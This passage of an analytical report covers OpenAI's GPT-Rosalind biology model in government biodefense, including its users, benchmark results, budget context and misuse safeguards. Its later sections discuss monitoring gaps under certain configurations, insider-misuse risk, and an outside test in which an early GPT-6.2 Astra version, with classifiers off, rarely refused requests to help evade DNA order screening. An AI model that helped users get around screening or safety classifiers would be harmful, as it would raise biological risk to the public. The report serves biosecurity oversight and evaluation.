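6. **Accounts.** The workspace owner creates a role for the eight users, switches GPT-Rosalind on for that role and leaves it off for everyone else. The owner also has to check people's other roles, because a permission that is off in one role can still come through another. A state health department asks for a login too, but OpenAI's standard terms forbid sharing access with outside users. The state would need its own approval.
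7. **Use.** The model reports that a rare virus has appeared in three cities. Before anyone issues an alert, two specialists rerun the code and find that one result came from a contaminated sample. *Undocumented:* who counts as an expert reviewer under Government Trusted Access, and whether OpenAI expects a record of the check.
8. **Change of purpose.** After the trial, the team wants to help design a vaccine against the virus. Countermeasure development is also an approved mission, but it is a different use from the one that OpenAI reviewed, so the agency goes back to OpenAI before starting. It may now need the Research tier, and its security official has to decide again if the new work involves unpublished data.

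## Who in government uses the model, and does it help them?

As of early December 2026, no federal public-health agency or allied government appears to be publicly known to use GPT-Rosalind. When OpenAI opened the model to government partners in May, it named a national laboratory, a university research centre that works largely for the federal government, and an international vaccine funder. It described their plans but gave no results. OpenAI's own tests suggest the model is somewhat better than a general one at laboratory research and drug chemistry. None of the tests was designed to measure outbreak detection or response planning, two of the main uses OpenAI offers to governments.

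### The institutions OpenAI named in May

| Institution | What it is | Planned use | Status on 29 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | Department of Energy laboratory, run by a contractor | Designing and evaluating medical countermeasures | Already collaborating with OpenAI |
| Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) | Nonprofit research centre of a private university, with mostly federal sponsors | Screening mutant enzymes | Intended to build the model into its platform |
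| Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) | International vaccine funder | Developing vaccines faster, including for Ebola | OpenAI was extending access |

Livermore is the closest of the three to a government user. OpenAI described a program there that combines AI, supercomputing, simulation and laboratory tests. In work of this kind, software typically proposes candidates such as antibodies, a simulation estimates how well each will bind to a virus, and scientists make and test the best few. They then use the results in the next round. Shankar Sundaram, who directs Livermore's Bioresilience Incubator, said his team was examining how AI tools could help scientists interpret complex data, pick stronger candidates and connect these stages more efficiently.

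Sundaram spoke of "advanced AI tools" and did not name GPT-Rosalind. Buntz reported that Livermore was pairing the model with its supercomputers. That is a fair reading, because OpenAI discussed the laboratory in its passage on government access. But Livermore already had other OpenAI models, and some of the work may run on those.

APL has the most specific plan. It wants to add GPT-Rosalind to a protein-engineering platform that screens mutant enzymes for use in treatments and countermeasures, and to help characterise new biological threats. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and a small change can make one more stable or more active. But an enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single mutants, since each position can take 19 other amino acids, and about 16 million double mutants. No laboratory can make them all, so a tool that ranks them well would save a lot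 of lab work.

CEPI's 100 Days Mission is an effort to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. As a funder, CEPI has to compare candidates and read a lot of evidence quickly, so it could benefit from the model without running experiments itself.

Los Alamos National Laboratory may be a fourth case. When the first model came out in April, LabCritics' *OpenAI Enters the AI-Bio Arms Race with GPT-Rosalind* mentioned a collaboration there on AI-guided protein and catalyst design. That is government research but isn't clearly biodefense, and OpenAI's May announcement mentioned Los Alamos only as a partner in its earlier biosecurity work.

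These organisations all do or fund research. Livermore can check the model's suggestions with its own simulations and experiments. During an outbreak, a public-health agency has incomplete case reports and perhaps a day to decide, so success at Livermore would be weak evidence that the model helps such an agency.

### Has any federal agency joined since?

The obvious candidates are all in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS):

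- the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which tracks outbreaks
- the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research
- the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and vaccines
- the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), which prepares for health emergencies
- the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a part of ASPR that pays for the development of countermeasures

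No public announcement appears to name any of these agencies as a user of GPT-Rosalind. In early December, OpenAI's product page mentioned public-health teams in general but no agency.

OpenAI has said more about its other users. In June it published a statement from the drug company Novo Nordisk, and its October announcement for academic laboratories described how they use the model. A well-known agency such as the CDC would be a valuable reference, so OpenAI would presumably name it if it could. OpenAI's silence is therefore weak evidence that no large public-health agency had adopted the model. The evidence is weak because agencies often avoid endorsing products, and a trial with a few scientists might never be announced. HHS uses ChatGPT, but that doesn't show that any of its staff have GPT-Rosalind.

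The Pentagon has its own effort to use AI for biodefense. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that a former health official who led Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's coronavirus vaccine program, was involved in work to speed up defenses against pandemics and biological weapons. Part of the work analyzes billions of small changes to antibodies to learn how to respond to new coronavirus variants. The newspaper did not connect this work with GPT-Rosalind.

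The position of allied governments is even less clear. "Allied partners" could mean agencies of countries allied with the United States, as in OpenAI's earlier cyber briefings for the Five Eyes, or organisations that share the mission. CEPI, the only international body among the three, fits the second meaning better. OpenAI's announcement also mentioned continuing conversations with partners "in the U.S. and abroad", so foreign governments may have been interested. No allied government appears to have been identified as a user since. Britain's AI Security Institute has worked with OpenAI on biosecurity, but that is different from using GPT-Rosalind for public health.

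### How much better is it than a general model?

An agency can use OpenAI's general models without the extra biological review, so GPT-Rosalind is worth that review only if it is noticeably better. In June, OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with the general model GPT-5.5. The last row of the table comes from a longer test that OpenAI published two weeks later, in which it called the model GPT-Rosalind, without a version number.

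| Test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 | Difference | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | 7.4 points | 5.3% |
| MedChemBench, June version | 27.5% | 25.1% | 2.4 points | 7.2% |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | 1.2 points | 31% |
| LifeSciBench, tasks passed | 36.1% | 25.7% | 10.4 points | Not stated |

LabWorkBench tests whether the model can link a change in a real laboratory protocol to its effect on the experiment, either to find out why something failed or to make it work better. A typical problem might be a cell culture that stopped growing after someone changed the temperature. OpenAI used proprietary data for this test, so the answers should not have been in the model's training data. The seven-point gain is therefore fairly good evidence that the model helps more with lab work.

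MedChemBench covers medicinal chemistry, the work of turning molecules into usable drugs. The June version tested whether a model could read chemical structures, explain how changing a molecule alters its effect, and predict its potency, toxicity and passage through the body. It also tested how well a model could weigh these properties against each other and work backwards from a molecule to a way of making it, which is called retrosynthesis. These skills would help a team designing an antiviral pill but have little to do with vaccines.

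GeneBench tests long genomic analyses in which a model must plan the work, check the quality of realistic data, build a statistical model and correct for problems along the way. The 1.2-point gain is so small that a different set of questions might reverse it. The token savings are more impressive because they make each analysis cheaper and probably faster.

OpenAI's product page makes the gains look larger by advertising a 53.7 percent increase in "performance per token" on GeneBench. This figure seems to be the June result restated. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 1.06 times as high as GPT-5.5 with 0.69 times as many tokens, and 1.06 divided by 0.69 is about 1.54. The 18.0 percent for MedChemBench and 19.6 percent for LabWorkBench follow from the June figures in the same way. A buyer who read the page quickly could conclude that the model is about 50 percent better at genomics, but it got about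 one more question right in every hundred.

The page reports that GPT-Rosalind passed 40 percent more LifeSciBench tasks than GPT-5.5, but that the gain per token was only 4.42 percent. If both figures refer to the same measure, GPT-Rosalind used about a third more tokens.

### What it does well and badly

LifeSciBench is the most informative of the four tests for a prospective user. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) describes 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists with doctoral-level training and industry experience. Each task resembles a request to a knowledgeable colleague, and more than half require the model to use a figure, table, sequence file or other attachment. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 25 criteria. A model passes a task if it gets at least 70 percent of the marks.

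The results vary a lot with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific communication (only nine tasks) | 71.1% | 56.3% |
| Translation from laboratory findings to treatment | 57.7% | 36.8% |
| Text only | 45.1% | 29.9% |
| With attachments or web links | 28.1% | 21.9% |

GPT-Rosalind did much worse on tasks that required an exact answer. It passed 24.0 percent of tasks requiring a sequence or structure and 14.8 percent of those requiring a number. OpenAI says stricter marking may explain part of this, since a small error can fail an exact answer. But a nearly right sequence may be useless to a scientist ordering DNA.

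In many of its failures, GPT-Rosalind got part of the task right. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the marks on average but passed less than 20 percent of the time. It might find the right evidence but overlook a constraint, or leave a calculation unfinished. These errors are awkward for a public agency because the answer can look competent to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

These results suggest that GPT-Rosalind would help an agency more with the first draft of an evidence review than with unsupervised analysis of sequencing files. CEPI needs to compare published evidence, which fits the model's strengths fairly well. APL's enzyme work is closer to the model's weaknesses, though a specialised platform built around it could catch some of the errors.

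OpenAI warns that LifeSciBench does not directly measure the model's effect on research, since real projects go through many rounds of new data and changed plans. It wants to study the model in working laboratories next. The closest evidence so far is from an experiment that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February. According to Buntz, an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 cut the cost of making proteins outside living cells by about 40 percent. But GPT-5 is a general model, and the result also depended on the robots and the people who prepared the samples.

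### Have newer models changed the picture?

In the October addendum on GPT-Rosalind-6, the current model, OpenAI grouped its tests of benefits under three headings: medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied life-sciences research. The June system card had the same three and one for laboratory work. Neither document had a heading for public health.

OpenAI's general models have improved quickly at the same kinds of work. At the end of June, OpenAI introduced GeneBench-Pro, a harder successor to GeneBench. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7 percent of it at the highest reasoning level and 31.5 percent in Pro mode. When OpenAI began building the original test, its best model scored below 5 percent.

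GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, thus scored higher on the harder test than GPT-Rosalind-5.5 had on the easier one a few weeks before. This suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already the better model for long genomic analyses, but the comparison is imperfect because the tests differ and the models may have had different amounts of time to reason.

Federal users already have the GPT-5.6 models, while the Discovery tier still runs on the June model. An agency that gets Discovery access could therefore be using a weaker model for some tasks, though fewer refusals may be reason enough for some teams to apply.

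At first sight, the progress in chemistry looks large. OpenAI released MedChemBench publicly on 20 November in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) listed the results. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5 percent of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2 percent.

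These figures should not be compared with the 27.5 percent that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored in June, because the two versions of the test differ. The public version has 99 questions from 117 papers and patents, and its four graded parts leave out retrosynthesis, which the June version included. It also appears to give partial credit. Some of the increase must be real, since GPT-5.6 Sol and the Astra models took the same test, but the scores don't show how far GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lags behind.

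*OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home, describes a MedChemBench question in which a model had to assemble a molecule from a given core and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra got it right ten times out of ten, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and built a ring of only 15 atoms.

Astra's scores fell to about half the available credit for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties, which are the harder decisions in drug development. In one question about drugs that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research, one compound worked at a lower dose, while another entered cells more easily and broke down more slowly. A chemist has to decide which advantage matters more. OpenAI said the results could not establish whether a model finds new drugs or improves laboratory decisions, and that the models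 might have already seen some of the published material.

The best recent laboratory evidence concerns proteins, which makes it relevant to Livermore and APL. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* appeared on 24 November, and the Chinese news outlet iFeng Tech summarised the numbers in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The work had two parts:

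1. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins that should attach to five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their target, or 10.9 percent, with at least one success for each target.
2. GPT-6 models rewrote parts of existing antibodies. For six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, 128 of 182 new sequences bound. For five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments still bound.

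The first result is below the 19 percent reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, though the targets and methods may differ. Even a success rate of one in nine is useful if the laboratory can test a few hundred designs cheaply. But the study used general GPT-6 models and measured binding to a target, which is a different property from the chemical activity that APL needs in an enzyme. The study makes APL's plan look more realistic, but it doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind can carry it out.

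### Does any test cover outbreaks?

OpenAI's published tests cover medical countermeasures much better than the other uses it offers to governments:

| Government use | Closest test of benefit | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Medical countermeasures | MedChemBench; LabWorkBench; the GPT-6 protein study | Vaccine trials and manufacturing |
| Diagnostics | Parts of GeneBench and LifeSciBench | Accuracy on patients' samples |
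| Early warning | GeneBench, for the analysis of sequence data | Whether the model notices an outbreak, and how soon |
| Response planning | LifeSciBench, for weighing and explaining evidence | Whether the plan would work |

LifeSciBench comes closest to measuring general usefulness, but scientists with drug discovery experience wrote it, and none of its seven categories of work is about outbreaks. GPT-Rosalind's score on tasks that required handling uncertainty rose from 29.3 to 44.8 percent. An epidemiologist would welcome that improvement, though the tasks came from another field.

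A proper test of early warning would use records from past years, some with outbreaks and some without, and hide what happened next from the model. It would count how many outbreaks the model found, how many days of warning it gained and how many false alarms it raised. False alarms could easily determine whether the model is useful. Suppose a surveillance system produces 1,000 unusual signals a week, two of which are real outbreaks. A model that catches 90 percent of the real ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would raise about 52 alerts a week, about 50 of them false, and a health department might soon stop reading them.

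Response planning is harder to score, because nobody knows how an epidemic would have gone under another plan. Experts could still compare plans written with and without the model for the same imagined emergency, if they weren't told which were which. The tabletop exercises that OpenAI recommends to governments would suit this well.

### The Ebola outbreak of 2026

Of the work described in OpenAI's announcement, only CEPI's Ebola work responded to a live emergency. Bundibugyo virus, one of several viruses that cause Ebola disease, was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz noted that the World Health Organization had declared a public health emergency on 17 May and that no licensed vaccine existed for this strain. The Ebola vaccines in use target a different species, Zaire ebolavirus, and doctors cannot assume they protect against Bundibugyo.

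OpenAI announced CEPI's access 12 days after the declaration. The 100 days would have ended on 25 August if counted from the declaration, though CEPI may use another starting point.

GPT-Rosalind could plausibly help with several early tasks, such as collecting past animal studies of candidate vaccines, comparing the surface proteins of the two viruses to see where existing antibodies might still attach, and looking for the fault in a failed laboratory test. Collecting studies mostly involves text, which the model handles relatively well, but comparing proteins requires exact work with sequence files, where it is weak.

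OpenAI reported in its June system card that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.5 on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

Later steps would probably take most of the 100 days. Somebody has to make the vaccine, test it in animals, produce enough doses and run a trial where people are still catching the disease. A faster literature review might save some days at the start, which can matter in an outbreak, but it doesn't shorten a trial.

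It has not been established whether GPT-Rosalind contributed to the Ebola response. OpenAI and Buntz described CEPI's plans on the day of the announcement, before there were any results to report, and OpenAI's current product page lists the biodefense program's areas of work but no outcomes. Good evidence would include a specific decision the model changed, such as CEPI funding or dropping a candidate after an analysis, and how long the same step would have taken without it. Progress towards a vaccine would not be enough, since CEPI had reason to pursue one anyway.

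### Do the agencies have the capacity to use it?

The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, proposed cutting HHS by 12.5 percent. It would cut $356 million from ASPR and end the Hospital Preparedness Program, which helps hospitals prepare for emergencies. It would spare ASPR's work on medical countermeasures and the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies. Buntz reported these figures, which are proposals because Congress sets the actual amounts.

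The request was more favorable to computing at the national laboratories, with $1.2 billion for AI at the Department of Energy, enough for seven supercomputers at its Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. The money would not go to Livermore, but it shows where the administration expected AI research to happen.

The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank in Washington, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in the first year of Trump's second term, with further cuts proposed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The council concluded that the administration's budget did not match its rhetoric. The government has also lost people and offices that might have used such a model. Reorganisations broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that dealt with biological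 threats.

Countermeasure research therefore has the best prospects. OpenAI has tested the model most thoroughly for this work, the budget request largely protected its funding, and laboratories such as Livermore have the staff and equipment to check the results. Outbreak response has had less testing, less protection in the budget request, and fewer resources for checking results. Hospitals also need staff and beds to carry out any plan the model helps them write.

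Whether an agency with fewer staff needs AI more depends on how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a scientist takes four hours to do a task by hand and one hour to check the model's answer, and has to redo the task by hand whenever the answer fails. At GPT-Rosalind's pass rate on LifeSciBench, 100 such tasks would take about 356 hours instead of 400, a saving of 11 percent. With GPT-5.5, the saving would be less than 1 percent. If each check took two hours, the tasks would take about 456 hours with GPT-Rosalind, which is longer than doing them all by hand.

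The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a failed answer may still contain useful work. It also depends on the agency having a scientist who can spot the failures. An agency that has lost its specialists would find it harder to tell a good answer from one that is merely plausible. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led the White House pandemic office under President Biden, told the Post that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less well prepared.

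## What guards against misuse once a government body has access?

Once OpenAI approves an agency, much of the protection against misuse depends on the agency itself. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses fewer biology questions than OpenAI's general models, and OpenAI released it in June 2026 without automatic monitors to block dangerous answers as the model wrote them. The model should still refuse to help with biological weapons, and OpenAI looks for signs of misuse. But the agency chooses which of its staff get accounts and has to watch for misuse among them.

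OpenAI has described these safeguards but has published little about how well they work. The GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card includes scores for the model's capabilities, but not for how often it refuses dangerous requests or how quickly OpenAI notices them. No independent safety test of any GPT-Rosalind model appears to be public.

### Why is there no real-time blocking?

Developers usually guard against misuse of a general model in two ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests (a model-level safeguard), and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that check the conversation and can block an answer before the user sees it (a system-level safeguard). If a user tricks the model into answering, a classifier may still block the answer.

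OpenAI relaxed the first safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and left out the blocking part of the second. Classifiers still help detect misuse, but they do not prevent the model from answering.

The June arrangement differs from a blocking system mostly in timing. If an employee asks a dangerous question and the model fails to refuse, a blocking system might stop the answer from appearing. Under the June arrangement, a classifier could flag the exchange and OpenAI could revoke the account later that day, but the employee would already have the answer. The threat of being caught may still deter people, especially agency staff who use the model under their own names.

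OpenAI has not explained in detail why it left out blocking, but the likely reason is false alarms. A team that develops vaccines against dangerous viruses routinely asks about them, and a classifier that reacts to the subject would interrupt much of the team's work. GPT-Rosalind is supposed to avoid those interruptions.

This is easier to defend for a small number of known organisations than for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. But it makes the choice of which organisations, and which people within them, get access much more important.

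### How do the four safeguards work?

OpenAI's plan consists of access controls, limits built into the model, monitoring with enforcement, and security requirements in the contract. Its internal Safety Advisory Group approved the plan and found that it sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI reviews the organisation before granting access, and the organisation then decides who gets an account. OpenAI has not described any check of its own on individual users, so a federal agency could pass the review before anyone decides which of its scientists will get accounts.

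**Limits built into the model** cover biology and cybersecurity. GPT-Rosalind refuses to help with biological weapons. It also keeps GPT-5.5's refusals on harmful hacking, such as deploying malware or stealing passwords. The hacking refusals matter in a biology model because GPT-Rosalind can write code and use software, possibly on a network that holds sensitive data.

These limits work best when a request reveals its purpose. When the purpose is unclear, a general model can refuse out of caution, but GPT-Rosalind will probably answer more often, whoever is asking.

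**Monitoring** is meant to find work on biological weapons, malicious hacking, unauthorised access, and use that differs materially from what OpenAI approved. OpenAI uses automated classifiers, patterns in account or organisation activity, and information from the customer. Specialists review potentially high-risk activity "where available".

A reviewer considers the apparent purpose of the work as well as its danger. If a team with approval to track viruses in wastewater began asking how to alter one, the mismatch could prompt a review even if no single question looked malicious. Trusted access makes such mismatches easier to spot, because OpenAI rarely knows what an ordinary ChatGPT user is supposed to be working on.

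How closely OpenAI can look depends on how the customer has set up the model. In the system card, OpenAI said the review process depends on "the deployment configuration and the information available to OpenAI". It did not say which configurations get which kind of review, but two differences probably matter:

- **Stored conversations.** If an agency arranges Zero Data Retention, a reviewer at OpenAI would have less to examine after a warning.
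- **Individual accounts.** In ChatGPT, each employee normally signs in separately. If the agency's own software calls the model through the API, OpenAI may see only the agency's connection and not the person behind each question.

Agencies with the most sensitive work have the strongest reasons to limit what OpenAI can see, so OpenAI's monitoring could be weakest for some of the users who most need to be monitored. An agency could fill that gap by keeping and checking its own records.

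**Contractual security** requires customers to verify who is signing in, give administrators control over access, set permissions by role and remove people who no longer need the model. These measures protect mainly against stolen passwords and forgotten accounts. A federal agency should have most of them already, because its own security rules require similar controls.

OpenAI did not mention regular audits or inspections in the system card, so it may depend on customers to report some failures themselves.

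### Why is the model rated High but not Critical?

Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI cited in June, a model has High capability in biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training create a known biological threat. It has Critical capability if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help.

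OpenAI used six tests to rate GPT-Rosalind-5.5:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Threshold for concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Correct errors in published laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 37.3% | None given |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct errors in unpublished procedures | 53.3% | 44.1% | None given |
| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions that normally require specialist experience | 81.1% | 78.3% | None given |
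| Virology troubleshooting | Explain why virology experiments failed | 51.2% | 53.7% | None given |
| Protein binding | Tell working proteins from similar ones that do not work | 3.1% | 0.4% | 50% |
| DNA design | Design better sequences than a free program | 13.6% | 13.8% | 80% |

The first four tests measure the knowledge and practical judgement that a beginner would lack, so they are most relevant to the High rating. The last two measure design skills that could matter for a new threat, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored far below the threshold on both. On the protein test, the model succeeded about 3% of the time, even though OpenAI counted a success in any of four attempts.

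OpenAI chose 50 percent for the protein test because errors compound over a project. A plan with four steps that each work half the time succeeds, on average, only once in 16 attempts, and laboratory experiments are slow and expensive to repeat. OpenAI therefore expects the danger to change significantly only when a model becomes fairly reliable at each step.

These results support a rating below Critical but don't prove it, because two tests can cover only a small part of what an expert might do with the model. OpenAI also did not publish the scores at which the first four tests would indicate High capability, so readers can't work out the rating themselves. They can only see that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI already rated High.

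OpenAI wrote that its model matched or beat GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. Its figures also show two tiny shortfalls elsewhere, of about one question in 108 on ProtocolQA and one attempt in 550 on DNA design, but neither affects the rating.

### Does the lack of virology training make it safer?

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on virology troubleshooting, possibly because it had no specific virology training. But GPT-Rosalind started with whatever the general model had already learned about viruses.

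Human experts have a baseline score of 21.6 percent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, also supplied OpenAI's virology questions. The two sets of questions may differ, but GPT-Rosalind's score of 51.2 percent on OpenAI's set suggests that it can solve problems of this kind better than many specialists.

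Training in other areas can also carry over to work with viruses. GPT-Rosalind gained nine percentage points on TroubleshootingBench, which covers virology along with genetics, microbiology and protein engineering. People who get better at finding mistakes in one kind of experiment often get better at finding them in another, and the same may be true of a model.

The missing virology training suggests that OpenAI added less dangerous knowledge than it could have, but it does not justify lowering the rating, which depends on what the model can do.

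GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has little knowledge that the general model lacks, so it adds risk mostly because it refuses fewer requests. The capability tests don't measure how often it refuses. To show this, OpenAI would have to test the model on requests ranging from harmless to clearly malicious and publish its refusal rate for each kind.

### What changed with GPT-Rosalind-6?

OpenAI changed its risk tests for the third model, which it documented in October. It kept the four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting but replaced the two design tests with four others. Three of these involve viruses:

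- one on the shells of AAV, a harmless virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapy
- one on how coronaviruses enter cells
- one on how viruses that infect bacteria evolve alongside small rings of bacterial DNA

The fourth test concerns the function of a human protein called SHP2. The new tests should provide more evidence about the model's abilities with viruses than the June tests did, which helps in judging a model that biodefense laboratories may use. OpenAI also included separate sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, whereas in June it relied on GPT-5.5's rating for self-improvement.

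The safeguards may have changed too. In June, OpenAI described "model-level boundaries", while the corresponding part of the October document is about "model behavior and system safeguards". System safeguards usually include classifiers outside the model, so OpenAI may have added automatic blocking, but the phrase could also refer to monitoring it already had.

The evidence of a change is firmer for the Discovery tier, where OpenAI has added safeguards and monitoring to GPT-Rosalind-5.5. The same model can therefore come with different protections, so an agency can't rely on the June system card to know which apply to its staff.

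### Could someone inside an agency misuse it?

The case for trusting government users is fairly strong. An agency has a public mission, and many of its staff have passed background checks. It can discipline employees who break the rules, and prosecutors can charge those who commit crimes. Its experts also have less to gain from the model, because the main danger at the High level is that a model gives a beginner knowledge that an experienced scientist already has.

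The anthrax letters of 2001 are the best-known reason for doubt. In September and October of that year, someone mailed anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the U.S. Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins had initially helped the FBI with the investigation.

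Ivins died by suicide in 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so the case never went to trial. The Justice Department closed it in 2010.

The scientific evidence was weaker than the government had suggested. Investigators had found a genetic match between the spores in the letters and a flask that Ivins managed. A National Academies committee that reviewed the science at the FBI's request reported in 2011 that the match was consistent with the flask as the source but did not prove it, and that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt, and the FBI had other evidence, such as records of his hours in the laboratory.

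If the FBI was right, an expert in a government biodefense program used his position to carry out the kind of attack the program was meant to prevent. His institute would probably have passed OpenAI's review, because it had a legitimate mission, a credible reason to work with anthrax and formal rules for doing so.

If the FBI had the wrong man, the case is weaker evidence about trusted scientists, but it is still relevant. The committee confirmed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which many laboratories used in research, so the sender may still have had some connection with a laboratory.

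The case does not show that such attacks are common, or that AI would have made this one easier, since Ivins had decades of experience with anthrax and would have needed little advice from a model. With a High-rated model, a more worrying insider might be someone with an account but only basic biological training, such as a data analyst or technician. That person could gain much more from the model's answers, but would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

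The safeguards give uneven protection against such a person:

| Control | Who carries it out | Protection against an approved user |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the organisation | OpenAI | Little, because the organisation is legitimate |
| Refusal of weapons requests | The model | Some, if the request reveals its purpose |
| Monitoring | OpenAI | Some, depending on the configuration; may come after the answer |
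| Access only for staff who need it | The agency | Reduces the number of possible insiders |
| Removal of old accounts | The agency | Stops former staff, but not current ones |
| Insider-risk controls | The agency | Most direct, but OpenAI does not specify them |

OpenAI requires "insider risk controls" but lets the customer decide what they are. These could include background checks, a way for colleagues to report concerns, or a second person's approval for sensitive work. A large federal laboratory probably has all of these, but a small public-health office may have none because it has never handled anything that required them.

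Federal security rules for the most dangerous pathogens apply to people who handle the pathogens themselves. They must pass an FBI security check, and those with access to the highest-risk group must also go through continuing assessments of their suitability. An analyst who only asks a model about these pathogens would not need the check unless the agency chose to require it.

The expert review that OpenAI wants under Government Trusted Access could help catch misuse, because a second scientist would see some of the model's work. But it is mainly meant to check that the science is right, and an insider could withhold any answers they wanted to hide. Regular checks of complete conversation records would work better, though they would expose confidential research to more people, so an agency would have to choose the reviewers carefully.

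### What do biosecurity researchers object to?

Researchers had warned that models trained on biological data could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, Axios reported when GPT-Rosalind came out. The scientists who called for tighter controls wanted to restrict the most sensitive data before it reached a model. Such controls would have an advantage over trusted access, because someone with a stolen account couldn't extract information that the model had never learned.

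At launch, OpenAI said that limited access would let organisations make the most of the model while reducing the potential for misuse. It also left specialised virology out of the extra training, which partly addresses the objection. But the gain on TroubleshootingBench shows that risk is hard to control through training data alone. Ordinary laboratory knowledge can also help with harmful work, and few scientists would want to keep it out of a research model.

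Another objection is that wider access lets more people misuse a less restricted model. In its June action plan, OpenAI again argued for equipping defenders early, "before less responsible actors can use similar capabilities for harm". That argument does not justify giving defenders a model without real-time blocking, since OpenAI could in principle give them the same model with more protection.

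SecureBio argued in December that the model itself still has to refuse dangerous requests, because users may find ways around classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. Its report was about GPT-6.2 Astra, a general model, but the argument also applies to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI released without classifiers that block answers.

### What can outside testing add?

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how an outside test can find a problem before release. OpenAI gave the group access on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public launch. SecureBio received several versions of the same model with different safeguards. One had all its normal protections, another had its biology classifiers switched off, and a third had no biological safeguards. The testers used the third version to measure what the model could do, and the other two to see how much of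 that ability a user could access.

One of the tests measured whether the model would help users get around DNA order screening. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, while previous OpenAI models had refused all of them. Sometimes the model made a request less dangerous before helping, but SecureBio warned that the help could still be useful for harmful work.

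The classifiers blocked every request to the versions with full protection, so someone who tested only the normal product would have missed the problem. SecureBio reported it to OpenAI on 30 October and received updated versions on 6 November. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in the test.

The result shows that a new model can fail to refuse requests that earlier models refused, even when the company wants it to refuse them. OpenAI could fix the problem within a week because someone had looked for it with the classifiers off. GPT-Rosalind does not necessarily have the same fault, since OpenAI trained it separately and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 came from an older general model.

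SecureBio chose its own methods, although it depended on OpenAI for access and received advice on getting the best performance from the model. It published a summary and a technical report on its methods and limitations on 2 December. GPT-Rosalind users have nothing comparable. OpenAI used SecureBio's questions in its own virology test, but that is different from letting SecureBio test the safeguards.

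Outside testers may have examined GPT-Rosalind privately. In its May announcement, OpenAI said it worked closely with external groups on tests before release, but it did not say that they had tested this model. Some findings are also too sensitive to publish. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of an exercise in which two pandemic science experts tried to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They worked in a secure setting and did not share the details beyond the testing group.

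OpenAI published only the experts' overall conclusion that the model struggled to combine known biological concepts into new threats. That is somewhat reassuring, because help with new threats is part of what would make a model Critical. However, the exercise was a pilot in which two people tested a general model.

The same system card described a test in which Sequitur Research, an outside group, studied how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. The project used harmless organisms and would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. There was no agreed score at which the result would become worrying, so outside testing can provide better evidence without settling how much risk is acceptable.

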